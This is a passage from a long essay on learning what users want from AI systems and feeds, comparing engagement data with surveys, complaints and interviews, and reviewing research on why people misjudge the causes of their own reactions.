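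The same 20 people then built an ideal feed from 15 Facebook posts for an invented user, such as an undecided 18-year-old. Their rankings were less similar to a popularity ranking than random orderings were. Most participants favoured reliable sources and a mix of political views. The researchers asked about an invented user so that participants would worry less about looking good, but this also changes the question, since someone might want an 18-year-old to read fact-checks without wanting to read any herself. Even in this study of stated preferences, two participants picked posts that didn't match what they said they valued. They wanted to build a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up with attention-grabbing posts.

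In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users about their own feeds. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets mainly by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. Users saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

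Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and hostility towards the other political side. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted in general, and a misleading one for politics.

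Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed that ranked about twenty tweets for each user according to that user's answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People had asked for less of the hostility that bothered them. Each user's pool of tweets was small, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of it, so it may have held few civil tweets from the other side. Participants in the news-curation study chose politically mixed feeds, but they were choosing for someone else and from posts that the researchers had balanced.

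The kind of behaviour a platform records can matter as much as whether it relies on behaviour or words. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They compared the ranking of values in users' answers with the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30 on average, but the values the algorithm promoted scored −0.15. Users' likes and reposts agreed fairly well with their stated values, scoring between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies showed almost no agreement, scoring −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

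People often reply to argue. A user who answers a post by calling it disgusting is more or less complaining about it, yet the platform may count her reply as interest and show her more of the same. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this creates a feedback loop, but they haven't tested the cause directly, and their data on users' own engagement came from only 149 people. In a replication, the algorithm's choices agreed very slightly with Republicans' values and still conflicted with Democrats'.

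Platforms have begun asking users directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's older rules of thumb classified a video as a match, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. This test favours asking because survey answers were also the measure of success, much as the lottery experiment favours observing. The new model still relies on behaviour, because its inputs include the platform's predictions of what each user will do, which it is trained to interpret using the survey answers. In a trial with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% without reducing total engagement, which rose by 5.2%.

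What people say can also predict their behaviour better than their past behaviour does. In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day returns better than engagement signals such as clicks and likes did, especially for users with little history on the platform. But these answers are forecasts, so they don't show whether users want to return. The woman with the video feed could truthfully answer "very likely" because she expects to be back tomorrow night, even though she wishes she wouldn't be.

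### When a longer session is worth less

A party host who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips might conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping that somebody will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been safe. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically, using a person with two sets of wants. Her impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app, and whether to leave when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The model assumes that the platform aims only to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

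Four numbers describe her evening:

- v̄ is the average value of a clip to her reflective self, for as long as it is interested.
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead, such as sleeping.
- q is the chance, after each clip, that her reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that a clip pulls her impulsive self into the next one, whatever her reflective self wants.

If she opens the app, the expected number of clips she watches, T, and the expected net value to her reflective self, S, are

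T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the clips she wants. The second covers the clips she watches after she has had enough, each of which makes her worse off by W. If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose, for illustration, that W is 1, v̄ is 2 and q is 0.8. With no impulsive pull (p = 0), she watches five clips on average and gains 5. If the platform switches to clips with a strong pull (p = 0.8), she watches nine on average and gains only 1. If it instead switches to clips with no pull that hold her reflective interest for longer, raising q to 8/9, she also watches nine on average but gains 9. Average sessions grow from five clips to nine in both cases, so the platform cannot tell from session length which change it has made.

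If the platform keeps increasing the pull, her sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6, where she watches ten clips and gains nothing. Above 5/6, she stops opening the app. An engineer watching the data would see one of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content has much impulsive pull and all of it is about equally valuable. The second condition matters even for someone with perfect self-control, because a platform maximising engagement might favour less valuable clips that she takes longer to tire of. A platform also shouldn't remove everything with a strong pull, since gripping videos are often more enjoyable to the reflective self too.

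A platform can find out which situation it is in by asking a sample of users how they feel about the time they just spent, and checking whether changes that lengthen sessions improve the answers. It can also ask how long they meant to stay. In the example with the strong pull, the woman wanted five clips and watched nine, which would be a reason for the platform to stop treating watch time as a measure of value. Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, but here the platform needs them only to interpret the behaviour.

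Some behaviour also helps show what people want. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, impulse was probably keeping them there. Observing for longer can also reverse a conclusion. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed a comparison group's. When Facebook removed some of its quality checks for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Long-run use is still not the same as welfare, but a single gripping video affects it less than it affects short-run use.

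The model treats the reflective self's wants as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong described, and it may be wrong about the woman with the feed. Her reflective self might disapprove of the hour of videos because of articles she has read about screen time, even if the videos do her good.

### Costly choices and cheap words

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than words, mainly because people have to give something up when they choose. A person can tell an interviewer that she would buy a gym membership without spending any money. Milli and colleagues note that stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour, and that people may adjust their answers to suit the researcher. Answers about what people would pay are especially unreliable predictors, since many people name a higher price than they would really pay.

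This argument is strongest when people feel the downside of a choice as they make it. The woman's late nights have a downside too, lost sleep, but she doesn't feel it until seven in the morning, so it can't do much to make her choice at midnight more considered.

Choices also reveal little about options that a person didn't have, notice or understand. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) discusses attempts to infer how much people value a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Those jobs differ from safer ones in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the extra pay is for the danger. The workers who take them may not have typical preferences, and they have to weigh small changes in the chance of dying, which people do badly. Even people who believe that life is priceless forget their seatbelts. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude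 that inferring preferences from behaviour is not automatically better than asking.

Nobody chooses between complete lives in reality, so researchers can't observe that choice and have to ask about it. One survey showed a broadly representative sample of about 2,900 Americans pairs of complete life stories, which varied in income, age at death and other respects, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. As in other surveys, the answers had no consequences for the respondents. But the researchers set the incomes and lifespans at random, which avoids a problem with inferring preferences from people's choice of dangerous jobs, where pay and risk can vary together with other factors.

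Two respondents who saw the same pair of stories agreed only 61% of the time. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a respondent's choice better than another respondent's did. As in the lottery experiment, a model can partly predict what people generally prefer without asking or observing the person it serves. Abdel Haq and colleagues did not test whether it can recover what a particular individual prefers, and a developer needs evidence from that person to learn their preferences.

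### Discarding mistaken choices

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rely on people's choices while allowing for mistakes. An analyst first discards choices that resulted from an identifiable error of attention, memory or forecasting, or a similar failure. In one of their examples, an American visitor to Britain looks left, sees a clear road and steps in front of a car coming from the right. His choice isn't evidence that he wanted to be hit. The analyst then ranks one option above another only if, in the remaining choices, the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the remaining choices conflict, the method gives no ranking. Other evidence can help the analyst decide which choices to discard, but the ranking still rests on choices.

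Suppose the woman watches until one in the morning, and at noon the next day she sets the app to lock at eleven at night. These choices conflict, so an analyst has to discard one to reach a conclusion. He could discard her choice to keep watching, because autoplay started each clip before she had decided anything, and conclude that she is better off with the lock. He could instead decide that at noon she forgets how much she needs that time at night, discard the lock setting, and conclude that she is better off without it. People do make both kinds of mistake, and the two explanations support opposite policies.

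The usual objection is that someone must decide what counts as an error. That is easy for the pedestrian, who was wrong about a fact and would say so himself, but harder for weakness of will. Psychologists could show that the woman didn't notice the time, but no measurement of her attention would show that a quick choice deserves less weight than a slow one. Her behaviour can't show this either, because many combinations of wants and errors could produce the same behaviour.

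Trusting what people say after reflection would not remove bias, because people may correct some prejudices on reflection but express others. When users in Milli and colleagues' study answered questions about individual tweets, they favoured their own political side. But in earlier research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, ranking by stated preference showed people less of their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did.

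A defender of Bernheim and Rangel can reply that an analyst who discards no choices has also made a judgement, which is that none of them was a mistake. That seems right. Their method at least requires an analyst who discards a choice to name the error he suspects, so that other people can dispute it, but it gives no way to settle the dispute.

A complaint can help here by identifying a particular choice and giving a reason to doubt it. If the woman says she meant to stop at eleven but the next clip had already started, an engineer can turn off autoplay for her and see whether she stops then. If she does, her account looks right. If she taps through to another clip every time, she may have been wrong about the cause, though she could still be right that the late nights are bad for her.

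### Conditions that favour each source

Coverage also affects the decision. A platform can record nearly everything its users do, while its surveys reach few of them. It can predict the missing answers, but one company told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers. Surveys can still be more representative than clicks, because a platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small share of users often produces most of the clicks.

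The table lists where to start in some common situations. Its evidence comes from lotteries, feeds and surveys, so it may not apply to other kinds of decision.

| Situation | Start by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The person often makes similar choices and feels the results at once | Observing | For Ellis and Huang, two informative choices matched a written instruction |
| She could gain by exaggerating, and talk costs her nothing | Observing | A real choice makes her give something up |
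| The product lets her continue without deciding to | Asking | In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse lengthens sessions just as value does |
| The harm arrives long after the choice | Asking, and observing for longer | Short trials at YouTube and Facebook gave results that later reversed |
| The system has little record of her | Asking | Bakhshi and colleagues found survey answers especially useful for such users |
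| She has never had the option | Asking | There is no behaviour to observe |
| Her words and actions conflict | Doing both | Changing one feature, such as autoplay, can test her explanation |

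## Collecting complaints and allowing for people who stay silent

Ways of collecting complaints differ in how much of a user's time they take. Pressing a button takes a second and typing a follow-up message takes a few more, while a survey or an interview can take many minutes. Whichever method an engineer picks, some people who have a problem will say nothing, and they often differ from the people who speak up.

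### Buttons and forms

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 products with generative AI features. Eight gave users no way to comment on those features. The others typically offered a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, often followed by a list of ready-made reasons or a text box.

The researchers also asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with an AI feature and report it through a prototype. People reporting an unhelpful answer used the thumbs right away. Some of those with a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it, particularly if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. Thirteen people are too few to show how common this is, but a count of thumbs-down could include many small disappointments and leave out some of the worst failures. Participants also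 disagreed about whether the thumbs under an answer were for rating that answer or the whole feature.

The ready-made reasons have a similar gap. Every list that Frik and colleagues saw covered the quality of the answer, such as its accuracy or tone, but only some covered bias, offensive content or harm. Some lists ended with "Something else" but had no box for explaining what. A company whose list omits bias might conclude that its users rarely encounter it, when the form gave them no way to report it.

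Few people press the feedback buttons. *UXBench* (2026) found that likes and dislikes were extremely rare in a random sample of 400,000 chatbot replies, and noted that clicking does almost nothing to help users finish their tasks. Users of Asta, an AI tool for scientific research, rated fewer than 2% of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). Those who do click are a self-selected group. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate very good and very bad conversations, in which case the ratings would under-represent the conversations in between.

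### What users type next

Users have a better reason to type a correction than to press a button, because the correction may get them a better answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such unprompted feedback in a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. One of them read the first 300 chats in which the user had written more than once. After the researchers removed offensive and non-English chats, 223 were left, and 77 of these contained feedback. They sorted the 101 pieces of feedback into five kinds:

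| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Points out an error and gives a correction | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praises or thanks the chatbot | "Thank you" | 9 |

Only 31 of the 101 cases openly point out an error, so a developer who searched for words like "wrong" would miss most of the dissatisfaction. Rephrasing, the most common kind, may contain no sign of displeasure, and a reader can recognise it only by comparing the message with the previous request. A request for clarification is milder, since it often means the answer was on the right track. Users rarely give praise, partly because they gain nothing by thanking a chatbot.

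The categories are fairly reliable but not sharp. When a second person read 68 of the chats, the two readers' agreement on what counted as feedback was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the cases both found, they put 79% in the same category. A language model given the same categories did worse. It flagged 134 passages, including only 58 of the 101 the human reader had marked. Some of its false alarms were debatable, such as one where a user heard how the chatbot worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?"

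Typed feedback still gives developers far more to work with than buttons do. *Reading Between the Lines*, the study of programmers' messages, compared typed feedback with thumbs ratings over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation, and the ratings produced much less data. But users mostly type about the answer in front of them. Someone who thinks a chatbot is making her lazy has little reason to mention it while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

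### Surveys and interviews

Surveys can reach people who would never volunteer a complaint. *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) describes a 1975 telephone survey in which interviewers asked 2,419 people in 34 American cities about recent purchases, from groceries to car repairs. When someone called a purchase satisfactory, the interviewer asked how it could have been better. In about one case in six, the person named a problem much like those that dissatisfied buyers described, which an ordinary satisfaction rating would have missed.

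A critic replied in *Complaint as a Problem Solving Mechanism* (1978) that the probing had magnified very minor defects, and that the interviewers came from an activist consumer group. If an interviewer keeps asking what could have been better, most people will eventually think of something, so a survey also needs to measure how much the problem mattered.

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on learning from human feedback and found that almost all the work on large language models relied on crowdworkers, who are recruited online and paid to do small tasks. The workers usually had to pick the best of two or more answers, mostly without an option to say that none was good. Without that option, a worker who thinks all the answers are terrible still has to choose one, and her complaint is not recorded.

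Interviews take the most effort, but the interviewer can ask what someone means. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude set up as an interviewer, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes people who began by talking about productivity and changed their answer when the interviewer asked what they hoped being more productive would give them. For some, automating email turned out to be a way to spend more time with their families, which a survey with "help with email" as an option would have missed.

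However, the interviews largely missed people who had tried Claude and quit because they were dissatisfied, since the participants were active users who found it useful. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which may have led participants to dwell on the positive.

### When people use the same word for different demands

Answers to open questions also show how little a tally of requests can reveal. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short instructions that 1,500 people from 75 countries had written on how an imaginary AI should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

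Those who explained what they meant by truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted facts with sources, preferably ones on which experts agree. Others wanted the AI to present all sides and let them judge, and a few wanted it to tell them unpopular things and ignore political correctness. If a chatbot reports that most experts reject a theory, the first group will think it truthful, while those who wanted unpopular truths may think it is censoring. Both groups could complain that a chatbot "isn't truthful", but fixing the problem for one would make it worse for the other.

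On other subjects, respondents disagreed openly. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of those who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what an AI will say or do, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. One respondent who opposed them described an AI refusing to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Many people also attached conditions, for example that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A developer could satisfy some of these groups by letting users choose, but that wouldn't satisfy people who want the limits to apply to everyone.

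Anthropic found a similar split. In its interviews, 11.7% of people worried that AI is too restricted, and 10.8% that it is too agreeable and doesn't push back. Someone could have both complaints and want a chatbot that refuses less and argues more. But a developer who responded to either complaint by making the model generally more or less compliant would probably annoy the other group.

The instructions in the first study averaged only 40 words, so they show what people thought of first. Only 30 of the 1,500 people asked for privacy, but the rest wouldn't necessarily give it up. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that people may not mention something they want if they already have it and take it for granted. Their percentages are also approximate, because two people who independently sorted the same answers agreed only moderately.

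### Why silence is ambiguous

About two-thirds of the million chats that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used ended after a single answer. The records look the same whether the user got what they needed, gave up, went to another chatbot, or believed a wrong answer.

Silence can mean that users are satisfied or that they have let a mistake pass, and there is evidence for both. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that only 1.25% of user messages were praise, and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. But in 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators found 48 errors, while users gave negative feedback only 11 times. Even if each of the 11 concerned a different error, users let more than three-quarters of the errors pass.

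The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how dissatisfied customers choose between leaving, which he called exit, and complaining, which he called voice. A firm that loses customers learns that something is wrong, but not what. Customers who can easily leave have less reason to complain, and those who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks because the shippers who would have complained loudest had already moved their goods to the road. Loyalty delays exit, because people who feel attached to a firm will stay for a while and try to improve it.

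Users can usually leave a chatbot much more easily than shippers can reroute freight, so developers should expect many dissatisfied users to leave without complaining. Developers can partly make up for this by contacting a random sample of people who have stopped using the product. Return visits are a weaker check, since people also come back to products they wish they used less.

### Which customers complain

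In the American survey of purchases, nobody in the household had done anything about 60.3% of the problems that people described. Someone had complained to the seller about 30.7% of them, and for 6.4% the household had only switched to another seller or product, or stopped buying the product. Households very rarely complained to anyone else, such as a consumer agency.

Britain's *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that in the year to spring 2024, consumers did nothing about 22% of their problems, well below the American figure. This is not good evidence that people have become more willing to complain, because the British survey counted only problems that had caused stress, cost money or taken up time, while the American figure includes grumbles about prices and minor defects that people mentioned when probed.

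How often people complain depends heavily on the problem. Leaving out complaints that were only about price, Best and Andreasen found that buyers complained about 72% of problems with dentures and hearing aids but 14% of those with cosmetics. They complained about 66% of bad appliance repairs but only 33% of problems with medical and dental care, perhaps because they did not want to antagonise a doctor. They also complained more about obvious faults, such as a broken or missing item, than about matters of judgement, such as poor design. If AI users behave similarly, a developer will hear far more often about code that crashes than about a summary that is subtly slanted.

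Whether people speak up also depends on who they are. Households with the lowest income, education and job status reported problems with 15.8% of their purchases, against 21.6% for those with the highest. Best and Andreasen thought it very unlikely that poorer households were buying better goods. They suggested that these households either expected shoddy goods, and so didn't see shoddiness as a defect, or felt powerless to protest. In the British survey, people in financial difficulty were more likely than others to report problems, but less likely to do anything about them. The surveys disagree about whether poorer people report fewer problems to an interviewer, perhaps because a small loss is more likely to cause stress to someone short of money. In both surveys, a count of complaints would understate how often poorer people had problems.

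People's reasons for not acting also matter. In Britain, people who took no action on a problem said in 27% of cases that it wasn't serious enough, and in 21% that they didn't expect to succeed. A developer can reasonably ignore most silence about minor problems, but silence from people who don't expect to succeed may hide serious harm. *When Consumers Complain* (Best, 1981), a book based on the American survey and on case studies, also lists intimidation and retaliation by sellers as obstacles to complaining. An employee who dislikes the AI system her manager has just bought may face similar obstacles.

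### People who expect little

People can also stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called the result an adaptive preference. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want something else, because the fox doesn't choose to change his mind.

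The economist Amartya Sen argued that this makes reported satisfaction a poor measure of how deprived people are. He cited a 1944 survey from Bengal, the year after a great famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but fewer than 3% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen didn't conclude that the widows were healthier, because they were among the most deprived people in the region. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water and seemed not to be angry about it. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to demand better, although their water had not got worse.

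Something similar could happen with AI. People who speak a language that chatbots handle badly may never have seen a good answer in it, and may think clumsy ones are normal. In Anthropic's interviews, 18% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Low expectations could be one reason, but Anthropic's explanations are at least as plausible. Its users in poorer countries may be enthusiastic early adopters, and people who have not yet seen AI affect jobs around them have less cause to worry.

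Many people object that it is paternalistic to discount what contented people say. An outsider who decides that a woman is satisfied only because she expects too little replaces her judgement of her life with his own, and he can dismiss any answer he dislikes the same way. People with serious disabilities, for example, often rate their lives much more highly than others expect, and it would be insulting to assume that they are mistaken. Adapting can also be sensible and involve no self-deception, as when someone gives up hope of becoming a professional dancer and comes to love teaching.

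This objection is strong against a developer who overrides people's answers, but much weaker against one who looks for more evidence by checking whether the chatbot's answers are worse in one language, showing users a better answer and asking which they prefer. If they still prefer the old answer, the developer has no good reason to insist on the new one. Silence also deserves less deference than contentment, because people who say nothing have not said they are satisfied.

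### Estimating harm from complaints

Suppose a chatbot gives advice on household bills to 1,000 users who are comfortably off and 1,000 who are struggling. In each group, 100 people lose money because of bad advice. Of the people harmed, 40% complain in the comfortable group and 5% in the struggling group, so the company receives 40 complaints from the first group and 5 from the second. If it goes by these totals, it will think the comfortable users have eight times as big a problem.

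If the company knows the complaint rates, it can correct for them by dividing:

People harmed = complaints ÷ share of harmed people who complain

This gives 40 ÷ 0.40 = 100 for the first group and 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 for the second. The company has to use a separate rate for each group. Across both groups, 45 of the 200 harmed people complained, or 22.5%, and dividing by that average would give 178 and 22. The total would be right, but the company would still believe that most of the harm fell on the comfortable users.

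The company can't calculate these rates from complaints alone, because complaints leave out the people who stayed silent. It has to survey a random sample of all its users, ask whether the advice cost them money, and see what share of those who say yes had complained. An opt-in survey wouldn't work, because people who like to complain may be more likely to respond.

Complaints are still useful after a survey has found that 10% of users were harmed, because they keep arriving between surveys and can show what went wrong. The company can survey occasionally and use the rates it measures to interpret complaints in the meantime, as long as those rates stay about the same. If it adds an easier complaint form, it will have to measure them again.

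Errors distort the estimate most where people rarely complain. If the company puts both rates five points too high, its estimate falls from 100 to 89 for the comfortable group and from 100 to 50 for the struggling group. Small surveys often produce errors of this size. Among 200 struggling users, the company would expect to find about 20 who had been harmed, one of whom had complained. About one time in three it would find no complainers, and the formula would then divide by zero.

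The formula also assumes that only harmed people complain. Suppose that 1% of the 900 unharmed people in each group complain as well, adding nine complaints to each total. The estimates rise to about 123 for the comfortable group and 280 for the struggling one. The struggling group's estimate rises more because the company counts each complaint from that group as 20 harmed people. The company should check a sample of complaints before multiplying them.

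The five complainers may also be atypical, and dividing doesn't correct for that. They may all have written about wrong totals, which are easy to spot, while most of the other 95 lost money because the chatbot never mentioned a discount. To allow for this, the company needs a complaint rate for each kind of problem as well as for each group, which requires a much larger survey.

A survey also can't count harm that people haven't noticed. CTSI, a British trading standards body, makes this point about the recent consumer survey, which covers only the problems that people knew about. If half of the 100 struggling users don't realise they lost money, the survey will find about 50 people harmed, of whom five complained. The company will calculate a complaint rate of 10%, divide the five complaints by it and estimate that 50 people were harmed. To find the others, someone has to check a random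 sample of the chatbot's answers against what the users could have paid.

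## Separating the reported problem from the proposed remedy

A developer has to decide how much of a complaint to believe. Neil Gaiman's rule of thumb is to trust readers who say that something is wrong, but not their diagnosis or remedy. Psychologists have tested part of that rule by asking people to explain their own reactions. More recently, computer scientists have measured how much each part of a complaint helps a language model correct its answer.

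### Why people misjudge the causes of their reactions

In the 1970s, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson describe the experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), where they argue that people often can't tell what has caused their own judgements.

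Another of their experiments is closer to a complaint. Viewers watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most people who saw the cold version found these features irritating and said this had lowered their opinion of him. In fact, they found his accent irritating because they disliked him. They were right that they disliked him, but a college that accepted their explanation might have paid for elocution lessons instead of addressing his coldness.

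People can also blame something that had no effect. Ninety students watched a documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for the cause of a reaction pick one that seems plausible rather than looking inward. To test this, they had women read a job application that varied in five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each detail had affected their judgements. Their reports had a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match) with the real effects on how intelligent they thought the applicant was, but −0.31 with the effects on how much they liked her. People who never saw the application and heard only a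 summary of the details guessed the effects about as accurately as the women on both questions. So the women seemed to know no more about the causes of their judgements than an outsider did.

On this account, people are right about causes that are both noticeable and plausible, such as when someone dislikes a stranger for hitting him. People do worse with small causes, background conditions and things that didn't happen. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress and overlooked an overheated bedroom. Similarly, a user might call a chatbot cold and quote a phrase it used, when she was bothered because it never asked about her situation.

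Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, objects that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. This distinction matters for theories of introspection, but less for a developer, because a diagnosis is a claim about causes.

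### Explaining a choice one never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people would give reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Participants picked the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but for three of the pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

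Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment ended, according to a summary in the later study *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they were now holding, and others gave reasons that fitted only the one they had originally chosen. The researchers called this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) presented it as a way to resume Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists often cited but had stopped building on.

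The effect has held up in other settings. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computerised version in Singapore in which participants noticed 16.9% of the swaps. After the first detection, they were more likely to notice a swap if they had felt certain of their choice. They also came to like, for a few minutes, the faces they had been misled into thinking they chose. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. *People confabulate with high confidence* argues that people invent reasons when they had only weak grounds for a decision, so how much they cared in the first place probably matters. A user with a mild preference between two chatbot answers may therefore give a reason that sounds much firmer than the preference is.

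The main recent criticism is that many participants noticed the swap and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured the pupils of people making similar choices on a computer, because pupils widen when people are surprised. Among the 56 people with usable recordings, pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person reported them, and participants often failed to mention swaps they had detected. Johansson had earlier told the British Psychological Society that interviews with his participants ruled this out. The newer experiments may have made swaps easier to notice, because they showed each picture for five seconds before asking for reasons and swapped eight of each person's choices, compared with three in the original.

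Whichever explanation is right, fluency is weak evidence that a stated reason is true. If Grassi and colleagues are right, the experiments also show that people will accept something they know they didn't choose, and even justify it, rather than speak up, which is another reason not to treat silence as satisfaction.

### When people do know their reasons

Other evidence suggests that people's explanations can be much more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had more than 700 Americans each make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained their choices. The average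 correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

Outsiders who saw all of a person's choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, did worse than that person. This suggests that people knew something about their reasons that their behaviour didn't reveal. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes, which underestimated people's self-knowledge.

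The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing, and then gave them a list of the features that could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no such list, and few people would have thought of the real cause. Someone who complains about a chatbot is usually like the shoppers, because nobody has told her what might be wrong. A developer could therefore get better diagnoses by asking about specific features. But naming a possible cause can also lead people to blame it, as the students' opinions about the noise suggest.

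People's accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of their own insight didn't predict it. So a developer can't identify the accurate users by asking them how well they know themselves.

All this supports only the conclusion that people can know they are dissatisfied without knowing why. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions and evaluations. This knowledge is less reliable when people compare the present with the past. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people wrote essays against their own opinions and partly persuaded themselves, then said they had held the new opinion a week earlier. A user who says a chatbot annoys her is probably right. But if she says it has become more annoying since last month, she is relying on a memory that may have changed along with her opinion.

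Many diagnoses are about the answer rather than the user's mind. A programmer who finds the wrong variable in a line of code isn't introspecting, so research on introspection gives no reason to doubt her. Diagnoses like hers need a different kind of test.

### Rewriting answers with the user's complaint

If a complaint contains useful information about what is wrong, a model given the complaint should write a better answer than one without it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using two public collections of chats. People in LMSYS were mostly comparing chatbots, while people in WildChat were using free access to GPT models for everyday tasks.

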